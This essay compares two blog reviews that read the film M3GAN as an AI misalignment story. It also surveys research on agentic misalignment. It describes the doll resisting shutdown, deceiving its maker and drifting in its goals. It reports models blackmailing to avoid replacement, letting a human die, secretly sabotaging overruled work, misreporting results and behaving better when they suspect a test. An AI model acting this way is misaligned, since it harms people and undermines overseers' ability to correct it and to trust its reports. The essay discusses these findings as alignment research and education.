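# Zvi Mowshowitz's review of M3GAN as a story about AI misalignment

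## The film and the two reviews

*M3GAN* is an American science-fiction horror film, with a good deal of black comedy, about a robot doll that kills to protect the child in its care. In January 2023 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published "Movie Review: Megan", a long essay that interprets the story as one about AI misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its makers wanted. He was responding to "Movie Review", which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had published shortly before. Both men liked the film, but they disagree about how easily its characters could have prevented the killings and whether the last act follows from what comes before it.

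### The plot

Universal Pictures released the film in American cinemas on 6 January 2023, and on a budget of $12 million it took $181.8 million worldwide.

Cady, a young girl, loses both parents in a car crash and goes to live with her aunt Gemma, a roboticist at a Seattle toy company called Funki. Gemma has been developing a child-sized android without the company's knowledge, and her boss, David, has ordered her to stop. When Gemma sees how much Cady likes an old robot from Gemma's college days, she finishes the android and pairs it with her niece. The film's title, M3GAN, stands for "model 3 generative android"; the doll is called Megan, and Mowshowitz uses "Megan" for the film as well. Pairing makes Cady the doll's primary user, whom it has to protect, and Gemma instructs it to keep her from physical and emotional harm. Cady adores the doll. Once David sees it at work, he wants to start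 selling it as soon as possible.

The deaths begin with the neighbour's dog, which has attacked Cady and the doll. The next victim is a boy who bullies Cady. Megan rips his ear and chases him, and he ends up in a road, where a car kills him. The third is the neighbour, who has been harassing the household about her missing dog. Gemma, by now suspicious, finds the doll's video logs corrupted or deleted. She powers Megan off and takes it to the company's laboratory, where it switches itself back on and nearly hangs one of her colleagues. It then kills David and his assistant in a lift and drives to Gemma's house in a stolen car. There it overpowers Gemma and then attacks Cady too. Cady uses the old college robot to tear the doll in half, then stabs the processing chip in its head with a screwdriver. As Gemma and Cady leave the house, a camera in the smart-home system switches on and turns towards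 them.

### How one review led to the other

Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist with a long-running blog, was then working on safety at OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT less than two months earlier. He joked that he had gone to see the film as research for that job. Mowshowitz belongs to the rationalists, a loose community of writers who care about clear reasoning, many of whom also worry about the dangers of advanced AI. He had earlier been a champion at the card game Magic: The Gathering, and he gained a following during the pandemic for his analysis of COVID data. He posted the review on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, and on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum.

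Mowshowitz had not intended to see the film because the trailer had put him off. After reading Aaronson's post, spoilers included, he decided that it "demanded a response" and saw the film that same afternoon. On 23 January Aaronson added a note to the top of his review to say that it had "nerd-sniped" Mowshowitz (caught him with a puzzle he could not leave alone) into writing a much longer one from "a more Orthodox AI-alignment perspective".

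Mowshowitz arranged his post by how much a reader wants to know in advance. It opens with what he calls a one-bit review, which answers whether to see the film in a cinema with "Yes." A short, nearly spoiler-free review follows. He puts the film in the third of his five tiers, "Good", which he equates with about four stars out of five on the old Netflix scale, and he thinks its score of 72 on the review aggregator Metacritic is slightly low. He says people who dislike the genre and have no interest in AI can safely skip it. The rest of the post, which is most of it, is a detailed analysis for readers who have never met the argument that AI will by default kill everyone. He calls the subject "don't-kill-everyoneism" to distinguish it from what companies tend to mean by safety, such as stopping a chatbot from saying something racist.

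Aaronson thought the first 80% or so was one of the best films about AI he had seen. As a cautionary fable about AI safety, he ranked it alongside or even above *2001*, *Terminator* and *The Matrix*. One reason was that the writers had tried to avoid the stock robot that wants power, speaks in a flat voice and is baffled by feelings. Megan gets steadily better at empathy, caretaking and emotional manipulation, and he found it entirely plausible that Cady would come to love the doll more than any human. The other reason was that, until near the end, Megan kills only to further its mission, never to rebel or gain power. He rejected the last 20%, where he thought the film abandons this logic. He also wondered how much the recent boom in language models had influenced the script. ChatGPT, at least, can have had little influence, because the crew finished principal photography in August 2021,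 more than a year before ChatGPT's release.

Mowshowitz was impressed by how many AI safety problems the film gets right, or roughly right, and he found explanations for most of what at first looked wrong. His central claim is that the characters fail at these problems in "easy mode", under conditions far more forgiving than real ones. His clearest example is competition. Nobody else is known to be building such a doll, the team is tiny, and no one is trying to steal the design, yet Gemma's superiors rush to be first to market and ask no safety questions. Laboratories with actual rivals face a much stronger temptation to do the same. The comparison helps show what a failure would consist of, but it isn't evidence of how often real engineers would fail, because a screenwriter chose to make Gemma fail.

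### Objective functions, specification gaming and corrigibility

Both reviews rely on a few technical terms. An objective function is the quantity that engineers build or train an AI system to maximize. A route planner set to "fastest", for example, maximizes minutes saved and ignores the scenery. Megan's objective is to protect Cady from physical and emotional harm.

Under Aaronson's review, a reader named Yair Halberstadt raised a complication about modern systems. Engineers use the objective function to score a neural network's output during training and adjust its internal weights, but the network usually has no access to the function and may just learn habits that happened to score well. Halberstadt's example is a network trained to walk a figure towards a target that always stands to the right during training. If the target moves to the left, the figure will keep walking right. Specialists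 therefore separate outer alignment (choosing an objective that captures what people want) from inner alignment (getting the trained network to pursue that objective). Aaronson replied that he knew all this, and had meant only that something like reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, had made Megan look very much as if it were maximising its objective. Halberstadt's point still applies to both reviews, because both reviewers infer what the doll should do next from the wording of its goal, and a doll with the kind of habits he describes might do something else.

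Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of a stated goal without achieving what its author wanted. A child does this by heaping toys on the bed when told to get them off the bedroom floor. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* gives a grimmer example, a thought experiment about a machine called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until events match a future its user has defined. The user wants to rescue an elderly mother from a burning building. The machine has an Emergency Regret Button as a safeguard, and any future in which the user presses it receives a huge negative score. A flaming beam then falls and crushes the user, who has barely begun to reach for the button. Because the user never pressed it, this future scores very well. Aaronson similarly describes Megan as taking its directive more literally than Gemma intended.

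Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let people correct it, change its goal or shut it down. A babysitter shows the same willingness if she turns off a movie when the parents call and tell her to, even though she thinks another half-hour would do no harm. Mowshowitz considers corrigibility the film's central theme because Megan at first obeys the order to shut off and later fights it.

### What a viewer has to grant

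The only defence for some things in the story is that there would be no story without them. Mowshowitz marks these with a cry of "PREMISE!", after which the viewer moves on.

One LessWrong commenter called it lazy writing to have Gemma build the doll, in Mowshowitz's summary, "At home. In a week." The commenter could not stand the device and asked whether it had a name. Another reader suggested "Cartoonland Time", from the website TV Tropes. The plot partly explains the speed. As Hyman Rosen pointed out under Aaronson's review, Gemma had been tinkering with the prototype for a long time, so the week covers only its completion. She could also draw on a mass of recordings that Funki's robotic pets had gathered in children's homes. A second LessWrong commenter objected that the recordings do not explain why nobody elsewhere had built a comparable general intelligence from other data. This commenter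 still counted *M3GAN* as one of the two most realistic AI films they had seen, along with *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), in which an American defence computer seizes control of the nuclear arsenal, and thought that what *M3GAN* gets right about AI more than made up for its shortcomings.

The complaint about missing rivals also bears on Mowshowitz's argument, because the lack of competitors is one of the forgiving conditions on which his reading depends. A more plausible script would have put other companies in the race and made Gemma's position worse.

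Aaronson thought the most science-fictional thing about Megan, as of January 2023, was its ease with the physical world. The doll walks and dances like a real child, carries all its computing hardware on board and does not break. When a reader reminded him of the robotics company Boston Dynamics' videos of dancing robots, he said he had enjoyed them but assumed they had taken a ridiculous amount of choreography and many takes. He asked what the best footage was of a robot handling objects in unfamiliar surroundings. He was not confident that the problem would remain unsolved for the rest of his life. He was amazed that a machine's fluent talk now seemed less fantastical than its physical skill, and he would never have predicted this.

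Aaronson also questioned Megan's power source. The film's only hint about it is a charging port that she seems to sit in every night, and as the violence mounted, he found it harder and harder to see why nobody could simply take out the battery. A viewer can accept the week and the dancing without conceding anything about AI, but the battery matters more because it bears on whether the people in the film could have stopped the doll.

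### Children with AI companions

Aaronson singled out the question of what will happen to children who grow up with powerful AIs as companions, a safety question he found thought-provoking and startlingly close at hand. Minutes before the crash, Cady's parents worry that she is addicted to her iPad. Gemma then lets her spend endless hours with Megan, partly to get back to her own work and partly because the doll makes Cady happier than any living person can. Aaronson wrote that, with small children at home who threw tantrums and refused to go to bed almost daily, he could easily imagine buying a Megan or two once the bug that made it murderous was mostly fixed. He would still play with his children and teach them, but the robot would take over the parts that call for "the infinite patience I'll never have".

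He left the question open, and Mowshowitz deliberately set it aside. Mowshowitz thought the film presents the problem well and does not pretend to have a solution, but he saved the topic for a possible later post. He made only a related observation, that within a week Cady regards Megan more as a person than as a doll, and that many adults would probably do the same with a machine this capable. The journalist Demopoulos also took up the theme in *How soon will M3gan become reality?*, putting the film's questions about parenting and digital play to robot ethicists.

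Near the end of his review, Mowshowitz lists some harms the film might do. One risk is that it gets people excited about the product, "and so we end up with 'at long last, Hasbro has created Megan'". The line adapts a well-known internet joke about a technology company that proudly unveils an invention a novelist had imagined as a warning. The mention of Hasbro also fits the script, in which, according to Concrete Playground, David is thrilled that Funki will now beat Hasbro with a doll he can sell for $10,000.

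The toymaker turned out to be Mattel, and its partner was OpenAI, which had employed Aaronson when he wrote his review. OpenAI's *Bringing the magic of AI to Mattel's iconic brands* (2025) announced in June that the two firms would work together on AI-powered play. Cheaper talking toys were already reaching children. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested seven of them for its 2026 report, and that a $120 stuffed panda gave the researchers a ten-point list of places to look for knives around the house. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, advises against AI toys for children aged five and under and urges caution up to the age of twelve, partly because the toys' design encourages young children to become emotionally attached to them.

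## A careless goal and a doll that resists correction

Mowshowitz traces the trouble to Gemma telling M3GAN to protect Cady from harm without thinking through what that implies. Few guardians would object to this goal, but it differs from both what is good for Cady and what Gemma wants.

Mowshowitz says there is more to life than preventing harm. A child who never risks getting hurt, for example, will not learn to ride a bicycle. The demonstration for Funki's board shows how relieving a child's distress can differ from helping her. As SlashFilm's *The 10 Most Disturbing Moments From M3GAN* describes it, Cady breaks down because she is afraid of forgetting her parents. Megan asks her for a happy memory, records it so that she can hear it again at any time, and sings to her. The board members wipe away tears and approve the product. The doll makes Cady feel better for the moment, but Gemma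 later tells Cady that Megan only distracts her from her loss. A machine that scores well whenever Cady stops crying will score at least as well by distracting her as by helping her grieve slowly.

Gemma's own wishes, which don't appear in the instruction, are different again, since she often puts her job before her niece. In *M3GAN*, The Writing Studio's article about the making of the film, screenwriter Akela Cooper explains that Gemma sees the doll as a way to take care of Cady without having to do it herself.

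The doll's goal also leaves out everyone except Cady. In the 2025 sequel, *M3GAN 2.0*, the doll apologises to the colleague it had nearly hanged. According to the transcript in Scraps from the Loft's *M3GAN 2.0 (2025)*, it tells him that its programming counted only what concerned its primary user, so it could not see him as "consequential". The scriptwriters added this explanation only in the sequel, but it describes the omission exactly.

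Megan has to work out the rest from what people around it say, and Mowshowitz lists some of Gemma's less helpful remarks. When the doll first asks about death, Gemma tells it that everyone dies eventually and that they shouldn't make a big deal of it. She says of the neighbour's dog, "either you put that dog down or I will", then tries and fails to get rid of it legally. After the bully dies, she says he is in a better place, and Megan objects that no heaven would admit such a boy. The doll later defends itself by saying that people kill for their own comfort all the time, and Mowshowitz thinks it isn't exactly wrong.

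### Does the doll game its goal?

All this could be called specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of King Midas, whose food turned to gold because he had asked that everything he touched do so, and of a student who copies someone else's homework to get the reward for doing well. Both get exactly what the words ask for. Cooper also describes Megan as a doll that takes its orders literally, as does The Grey Matter's *assorted thoughts on m3gan*, a blog post that also treats the film as a story about alignment.

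Mowshowitz disagrees. He calls Megan "a super generous and friendly genie". A machine that really minimised harm to Cady might keep her sedated, or kill her painlessly in her sleep, since she could then come to no further harm. Megan does neither, and he does not find it overprotective. It also fails to take the larger strategic steps that would best serve its goal. In a footnote he pictures a genie that wants to help and has been given nothing to work with, "or simply Keep Summer Safe". That line comes from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, in which a man leaves his granddaughter Summer in his spaceship and orders it to keep her safe. The ship kills a stranger who approaches and, after she objects, paralyses the next one.

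The label fits some of Megan's acts better than others. The dog had bitten Cady and Gemma wanted it dead, so Mowshowitz finds it hard to call that killing misalignment. The killings of the bully and the neighbour are closer to the textbook case, because they remove a source of harm to Cady in a way Gemma would never have accepted. The attack on Cady does not fit, since it breaks both the letter and the spirit of the goal. Cooper and Mowshowitz also focus on different parts of the instruction. Megan takes it literally in applying it only to Cady, but she interprets "harm" broadly.

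The sequel comes closer to showing the behaviour that Mowshowitz found missing. The doll takes Cady, Gemma and two colleagues to an underground bunker and refuses to let them leave, because it can find no future in which Cady stays safe above ground. Gemma calls the bunker a prison, though it meets the goal as worded very well.

### Damage as a rival explanation

All of this assumes that the goal caused the killings. But a spark appears at the doll's neck during the dog's attack, and according to some plot summaries, the doll became independent after a short circuit at that moment. If the damage turned Megan violent, the story would be about a broken machine, and a better goal might have made no difference.

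In Mind Matters' *Megan Review, Part 3* (2023), Gary Varner considers this possibility. He would prefer it, because a fault in the safeguards would make the plot coherent, but he concludes that the film's writers favour another explanation, in which Megan had become self-aware before it met Cady. His evidence is the final conversation, where the doll remembers Gemma building it. Gemma apologises for not programming it properly, and it denies that her program is the problem. Varner suspects that someone added the spark in post-production to repair the story, though he admits that he can't be sure. The crew did reshoot scenes at that stage, but the known reason was to reduce the violence for a PG-13 rating.

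Megan's denial that its program is to blame need not mean that it had become self-aware. Mowshowitz quotes its complaint to Gemma: "You gave me a learning module and hoped I would figure it out." By that account, there was hardly any program to blame, which supports his reading.

The filmmakers also point to the goal. According to The Writing Studio, the producer James Wan asked for the doll's worst acts to stem from a programming decision of Gemma's, and Cooper thought this made the story more heartbreaking. The critic Bui, in *M3GAN ending explained*, dates the turn to violence from the order to protect Cady. According to Kinolab's catalogue of clips, *M3GAN (2022)*, Gemma delays the launch because she believes Megan has taken its objective too far. In the sequel she tells the doll that it is "a program that misread its objective". The timing can't settle the cause, because the order and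 the dog's attack both come before the first killing. The spark could indicate a fault in the safeguards, but there is much better evidence that the filmmakers meant the goal to be the cause.

### How Megan resists, and why

Megan's resistance to correction, which Mowshowitz treats as the film's central theme, grows in stages. The doll obeys at first, then starts to correct the humans. For example, when a session with the therapist leaves Cady in tears, the doll remarks pointedly on who made her cry.

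The first real contest between Gemma and Megan comes at night, after Gemma has found the missing video logs and looks up from her laptop to see the doll watching her. Gemma asks whether she did something wrong, and the doll replies that it needs more specific parameters, which is a fair description of her mistake. When she asks whether it has hurt anyone, it gives only a vague answer. Gemma tries to shut it down, but it has found ways around most of the safeguards, so she has to distract it with a pen to reach a manual switch behind its ear.

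In the laboratory, Megan also overrides the switch. When Gemma calls a colleague to say they must shut the doll down, Megan intercepts the call and answers in the colleague's voice. Megan then attacks. So the doll argues, tries to keep Gemma away from the switch, overrides it, and finally uses force.

A system can behave like this without fearing death. Once Gemma switches Megan off, the doll can no longer protect Cady from harm, so almost anything that keeps it running serves its goal. This is an example of what specialists call instrumental convergence, in which systems with very different goals have reason to take the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. A character in the sequel explains the idea with a well-known thought experiment about an AI that is asked to make as many paper clips as possible and destroys the world to do it. Looper's *The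 Ending Of M3GAN Explained* applies the same thought experiment to the first film. The Grey Matter would have liked Megan to explain why it resists being switched off, and suggests the line "If I let you turn me off, how can I protect Cady?"

Telling such a system to also accept correction does not remove the conflict. The alignment researcher Max Harms, as summarised by the interviewer Wilbin, objects that earlier approaches treated corrigibility as a constraint on some other goal, and that the other goal kept giving the system reasons to get around it. He proposes making corrigibility the only goal. This remains a theory that almost nobody has tested in practice, but his diagnosis fits Megan well, because the doll fights the off switch in order to protect Cady.

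A goal-directed system also has a reason to protect its goal. At one point Gemma tries to change Megan's objective, and the doll tells her that the change worked and that Gemma is now a second primary user. Mowshowitz is sure this is a lie. Megan judges the change by its current goal, and a future Megan that divided its care between two people would do less for Cady. Refusing openly would also put the goal at risk, because Gemma would try again or shut the doll down. By pretending to agree, Megan keeps its goal and stops Gemma from trying again.

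He infers the lie from Megan's later behavior, which is strong but not conclusive evidence. By the end, the doll has threatened to rip out Gemma's tongue and put her in a wheelchair, which is hard to square with treating her as a primary user. But Megan might have accepted the change and then reverted before the final fight, since its last statement about its goal suggests that the goal could shift.

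### "I have a new primary user now: me"

The doll makes that statement when Cady orders it to turn off. In Creepy Catalog's wording, Megan replies that this won't work anymore and adds, "I have a new primary user now: me." Mowshowitz also considers that the doll may be lying. If it is telling the truth, he says, this is a case of value drift.

In Mowshowitz's account of the drift, X is Megan's original objective, to minimise harm to Cady. Megan must be able to act to achieve X, so it must resist anyone who tries to stop it or switch it off. He calls that ability Y. Changing its objective from X to X+Y, or even to Y alone, might help the doll do better at X. Mowshowitz says people do this all the time. For example, someone who starts saving money to make their family secure may end up keeping it from them.

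One difficulty with this account is that a doll clever enough to protect its goal from Gemma should also avoid changing that goal itself. While it cares only about X, it can pursue Y when Y is useful and drop Y when it isn't. If it adopts Y for its own sake, the two may later conflict. They do in the last scene, where the main threat to Megan is Cady, so Y requires the doll to attack her when X would require it to give way. The Grey Matter calls the moment a "Terminator turn" and says it makes little sense for Megan to rewrite its ultimate goal.

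The account makes more sense if the change happens to Megan through learning. Mowshowitz points to the pressure on the doll from repeated attempts to shut it down or change its behavior. If resistance keeps succeeding, a learning system may come to value resistance for its own sake without deciding to. He recalls that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in its early days as SIAI, put great weight on keeping an AI's goal constant while the AI improved itself. By 2023, he writes, essentially nobody was still attempting this, "so we'd better hope these fears were largely unfounded".

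### From one household to the planet

The fear was greatest for an AI that keeps getting more capable. Megan has a learning module and internet access, and is always looking for ways to improve. By the third act it can fake a colleague's voice on a call and break into phones and security systems at will. In recursive self-improvement, an AI gets better at improving itself, so each gain makes the next one easier. Mowshowitz admits that Megan never focuses on this or seeks computing power, and learns new skills only when it has an immediate use for them. But he thinks there is a good chance it is at most one step from taking over resources that would speed up its growth and make it impossible to shut down.

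From there, Mowshowitz predicts "full planetary doom". The doll would take control of the universe in the name of protecting Cady and destroy almost everything of value, "quite possibly more than all value", which presumably means the result would be worse than nothing.

A LessWrong commenter doubted that Megan would bother to take over the world. That might bring slightly more reward in 80 years, whereas killing the dog or the bully improves Cady's life immediately. A system that discounts the future, valuing a benefit less the later it comes, would choose killing. Megan might also lack the computing power to evaluate such long plans. When someone objected that a human could think that far ahead and Megan seemed clever enough, the answer was that thinking of a plan is easier than judging its chances of success. A person could imagine seizing the government to spend all its taxes on medical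 research for a loved one, but could hardly estimate the odds over years and thousands of steps, many of which end in reprisals against them both.

How much this matters depends on the discount rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that the doll multiplies the value of a benefit by the same factor for each year of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a benefit ten years away is worth about 35% of what it would be worth today. With a factor of 0.5, it is worth only about 0.1%, so a ten-year plan to take over the world would have almost no appeal to the doll.

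Another commenter replied that power becomes useful long before that. A little money buys Cady plasters, and more money hires bodyguards. Even at a yearly discount factor of 0.5, a benefit one year away keeps half its value, so a doll that looked only one step ahead could still become steadily more powerful. This commenter expected the doll to stop where the next step meant breaking the law and the risk of getting caught was high. That may be too hopeful. The first commenter had used discounting to explain crime, because someone who gives little weight to the future is hardly deterred by prison. A short-sighted Megan would be bad at taking over the world but would kill quite readily, which is close to what happens in the film. In the sequel, after two years in hiding, it has used credit fraud to pay for the bunker and has left the rest of the world alone.

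Yair Halberstadt raises a more basic challenge to the forecast by pointing out that a trained network may have only habits and no aim. A doll with rules such as "get rid of whoever upsets Cady" and "fight anyone who reaches for the switch" could do most of what Megan does, but those rules would not lead it to seize the planet. Aaronson replies that he meant only how the doll appears to behave. That is enough to defend his description of the film, but it is much less help to Mowshowitz, who has to predict what Megan would do in new situations. If the doll plans so badly because it imitates the children in its training data, as Mowshowitz suggests, its behavior is even harder to predict.

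### The missing treacherous turn

An AI that planned ahead could do better than resist openly. It could make a treacherous turn, behaving well while it was weak and turning on its makers once they could no longer stop it. Mowshowitz finds this "notable by its absence" from the film. Megan does deceive people, as when it lies to Gemma about the second primary user and stays limp in the laboratory until someone unplugs it, but each deception addresses only an immediate problem. Megan nearly wins, and Mowshowitz thinks it would certainly have won if it had been helpful and obedient until it was too powerful to stop.

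Mowshowitz considers Megan's early defiance lucky for Gemma because it warns the doll's makers of a fatal error while they can still correct it. He expects such warnings to stop as AIs become more capable. He calls Megan's defiance "your best possible situation", a phrase he borrows from the *Magic: The Gathering* judge Tony Parodi, who used it for players who had no opponent and so won automatically.

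Open warnings were still appearing in late 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI had by then published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. However, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), Anthropic's new model was more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected a test, and the company says this makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. Developers therefore have less reason to feel reassured when a model behaves well in a test.

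## Whether the killings were easy to prevent

Aaronson calls the murders "a trivially fixable alignment failure", though he adds that he does not think alignment in general is easy. His argument draws on Isaac Asimov's laws for fictional robots. The First Law forbids a robot to harm a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second tells it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. For much of the film, Megan cares for its user brilliantly, follows her wishes and protects her, and Aaronson takes this as understanding the Second Law. He argues that a machine that can do this could also understand that it must not harm people and that this rule comes first.

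The film's plot gives this argument considerable support. Gemma gives the doll one instruction about protecting Cady, and the doll bases nearly all its conduct on it. If she could instil that instruction, she should be able to instil another, and "don't kill anyone" is a much simpler idea than "protect a child from emotional harm".

### Two ways to rank the rules

Mowshowitz replied that Megan already has ranked rules, with protecting Cady above obeying Gemma, and that the film shows why they fail. If obedience can't override protection, he said, the obedience rule might as well not exist, because everything Gemma does affects Cady's safety.

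Suppose Gemma tells the doll to stay on its charger while she takes Cady to the park. Megan first estimates how obeying would affect Cady's risk of harm. Say the risk is 2 in 10,000 if Megan stays at home and 1 in 10,000 if it comes along (both figures are invented). Protecting Cady ranks above obeying Gemma, so Megan goes to the park despite the order. If Cady would be safer without the doll, Megan stays on the charger, but it would have done so without the order. The order could change what Megan does only if the two risks were exactly equal, and a machine that makes fine estimates will almost never find that they are.

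An engineer could tell Megan to ignore small differences in risk. She would then obey orders about the trip to the park, as a babysitter does even when she thinks the parents are slightly careless. Mowshowitz rules out such compromises with the words "No cheating", though he notes that Asimov explored one in *The Robots of Dawn*, where a character claims to have strengthened the Second Law enough that it could overcome the First. Ignoring small differences in risk would not help much with an order to switch off, because Megan would see a large risk to Cady in obeying it.

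This is enough to reject Megan's own rules, but Aaronson proposed different ones. He ranks "harm no one" above the doll's care for its user. The two rules seldom conflict, since most of what Megan does for Cady hurts nobody, so the lower one would still guide much of the doll's behaviour. A doll that followed them would not have ripped the bully's ear, killed the neighbour or attacked anyone in the laboratory, though the rules would not have protected the dog. Mowshowitz dismisses this ranking in a sentence, writing that "it is easy to see why none of this solves your problems", and does not say what the problems are.

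A rule against hurting people would stop the killings, but the doll could still lie to Gemma, delete video logs and refuse to switch off, so nobody could correct it. Asimov's full First Law is riskier than a plain ban on violence, because it also forbids standing by while someone comes to harm. That would give the doll a goal like the one Gemma gave it, extended from one child to everybody. In a comment under Aaronson's review, David Karger recommended Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", a story from the 1940s in which robots built to guard people from harm end up forbidding them almost everything. Mowshowitz points out in a footnote that two of Asimov's own robots invent a law to protect humanity as a whole, develop mind control and enslave humanity in a hive mind.

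A plain ban on harming people avoids that outcome. Aaronson claimed only that the killings were easy to prevent, so the argument about ranking does not refute his claim.

A commenter named David exposed a missing step in Aaronson's argument between what the doll could understand and what it would do. He told Aaronson that an AI intelligent enough to understand Asimov's laws "is also intelligent enough to deceive humans". Megan could recite the laws perfectly while pursuing something else, and Gemma could not tell the difference by asking. David's point does not make deception likely, because a machine also needs a reason to deceive.

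A LessWrong commenter agreed with Mowshowitz about Asimov's laws and was glad he had explained why they would not save anyone from Megan. The commenter had just watched an interview in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, despaired of people ever taking alignment seriously. They admitted that the interview had influenced their reaction to Aaronson, whom they did not want to criticise, given his disclaimer. They offered no further argument against putting "harm no one" first.

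### Models that knew the rule

In 2023 the two men could only argue about what a capable machine would do with such a rule. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) described an experiment similar to Megan's situation. The researchers gave 16 language models from several developers the role of Alex, an AI agent that handles email at a fictional company. In the main version, they told Alex to serve American interests. Alex then learned from the emails that the company was adopting a more global outlook, that an executive called Kyle was about to replace Alex with a system that shared this outlook, and that Kyle was having an affair. Nobody told Alex to blackmail Kyle, but the researchers blocked the ethical alternatives. For example, Alex could not reach the chief executive, and colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind.

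Across 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 80% and DeepSeek-R1 79%. Llama 4 Maverick did not use it with this prompt. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals, no model blackmailed anyone.

In a more contrived version, Kyle was trapped in a server room with deadly heat and too little oxygen, and Alex could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. The prompt permitted this only if Alex was certain the alarm was false. Anthropic reported results for ten models, leaving out any that cancelled more than 1% of calls when the scenario gave them no reason to let Kyle die. Seven of the ten cancelled the call in more than half of their runs. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94% and Claude Opus 4 in 65%, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 hardly ever did.

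The researchers also tried something close to Aaronson's remedy. They added instructions to the prompt not to jeopardise human safety, use people's private affairs as leverage, or give confidential information to outsiders. Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%. In another scenario, where it could leak secret defence blueprints to a competitor, the leak rate fell only from 96% to 75%.

The models understood that what they were doing was unethical. Grok 3 Beta described using the affair as "risky and unethical" in its written reasoning and still judged that it might be the most effective option. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Mowshowitz quotes Aengus Lynch, one of the study's authors, as saying that safety training had produced models that understand ethics but "doesn't reliably make them choose ethics under pressure". Aaronson's argument depends on the doll both understanding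 ethics and choosing to act ethically under pressure.

One result is more favorable to Aaronson, who wanted the rule against harm to come first. The researchers gave Opus 4 various goals that conflicted with the company's plans, this time with no threat of replacement. It leaked documents in 57% of runs when its goal was to serve American interests, but in 2% when its goal was to let ethical principles guide every decision. Ethics seems to have worked much better as the main goal than as a warning attached to another goal.

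The scenarios were very artificial, and the blogger Nostalgebraist called the approach "deeply, offensively unserious work". According to Mowshowitz, Nostalgebraist then wrote more realistic versions, found that Opus 4 still often schemed to preserve itself, and considered this more alarming than the original results. Anthropic also asked Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic warns that what a model writes about its beliefs may not reflect how it reaches a decision.

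Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the test. Examples of good behaviour alone were not enough to achieve this. When researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios like the test in which the AI behaved properly, its rate of misconduct across three such tests fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to 3% when the AI in the examples also explained its behaviour in terms of its values.

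*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer technical account, suggests that the older model took the emails for the start of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act. The model probably learned this from science fiction, much of which resembles *M3GAN*. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misconduct.

So Anthropic did fix this particular failure, as Aaronson would have predicted, but it took a research programme. The perfect scores also call for caution because, according to Kutasov and colleagues, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios resembling the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more than later models in unfamiliar situations. *From 8B to Frontier* (2026), an outside replication with 22 models, found almost no harmful behaviour in the latest Claude and GPT models, but several DeepSeek and Gemini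 models often resorted to blackmail even when instructed not to endanger people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the scenario as a test, which may account for some of its good conduct.

New scenarios have revealed other failures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a simulated AI laboratory where the agent had objected to an experiment and the team had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly tampered with the work in 11 of 20 runs. In one run, it replaced a crucial file with one full of zeros, reported that the job had succeeded, and admitted it only when the project leader asked pointed questions. Of the other eleven models, only Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention, once. A test for blackmail would not have caught this kind of deception, which is the kind David had in mind.

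### Every possible precaution

Gemma and her team never get as far as ranking rules. At the start of the third act, one of her assistants says they don't know why this is happening, since "we took every possible precaution". Mowshowitz counts zero precautions. By then the team knows the doll is a killer, and they have physically connected it to the company's network, assuming it is off. A LessWrong commenter suggested that "epsilon precautions", a mathematician's term for next to none, would be more charitable, since the team may have played with the prototype a little to see whether it was safe around children.

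Aaronson complained that the film blames the disaster, "somewhat ludicrously", on Gemma not having time to install the right safety modules. Another of his readers, Zalman Stern, defended her with a mock history of the installation. In it, Gemma rebuilds the system several times and spends two days on software that won't install, and then the finished product crashes because the safety vendor's lawyers don't trust the source of one component.

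Mowshowitz thinks that no amount of time would have helped Gemma, the doll's designer. She has no security mindset, the habit of looking for ways a system could fail or be turned against its makers, and she never considers the real problems. If she had taken the kind of precautions that real laboratories take, he expects that she would have hidden the early signs of trouble and made things worse, because the doll would have gone into mass production before it turned on people. He says that one could reasonably prefer her approach of doing nothing, since a doll that fails early may get the project shut down.

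That may be right about the doll's goals, but some useful precautions require no theory of alignment. A reader called Ose pointed out under Aaronson's review that nobody has a good reason to give a household robot limbs strong enough to throw adults across a room. Another precaution is removing the battery. A reader called Corbin warned that this isn't simple with a hostile robot, and guessed that anyone who tried it on Boston Dynamics' robot dog, Spot, would get one attempt before it broke their fingers. Aaronson answered that the engineers in the film have Megan disabled and seemingly under total control before it wakes up. They could have taken the battery out then, and David and his assistant would probably have survived. This would not have saved the neighbour, who was already dead, or dealt with any copy of Megan that had escaped into other machines.

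### The hurry to launch

Gemma goes along with her superiors' rush to be first to market. Mowshowitz observes that she could have worked on the company's virtual pet and not told her boss about Megan, but she had no worries about safety and cared more about her career. She still hopes for a launch even after she suspects the doll is a serial killer, which Mowshowitz found entirely believable.

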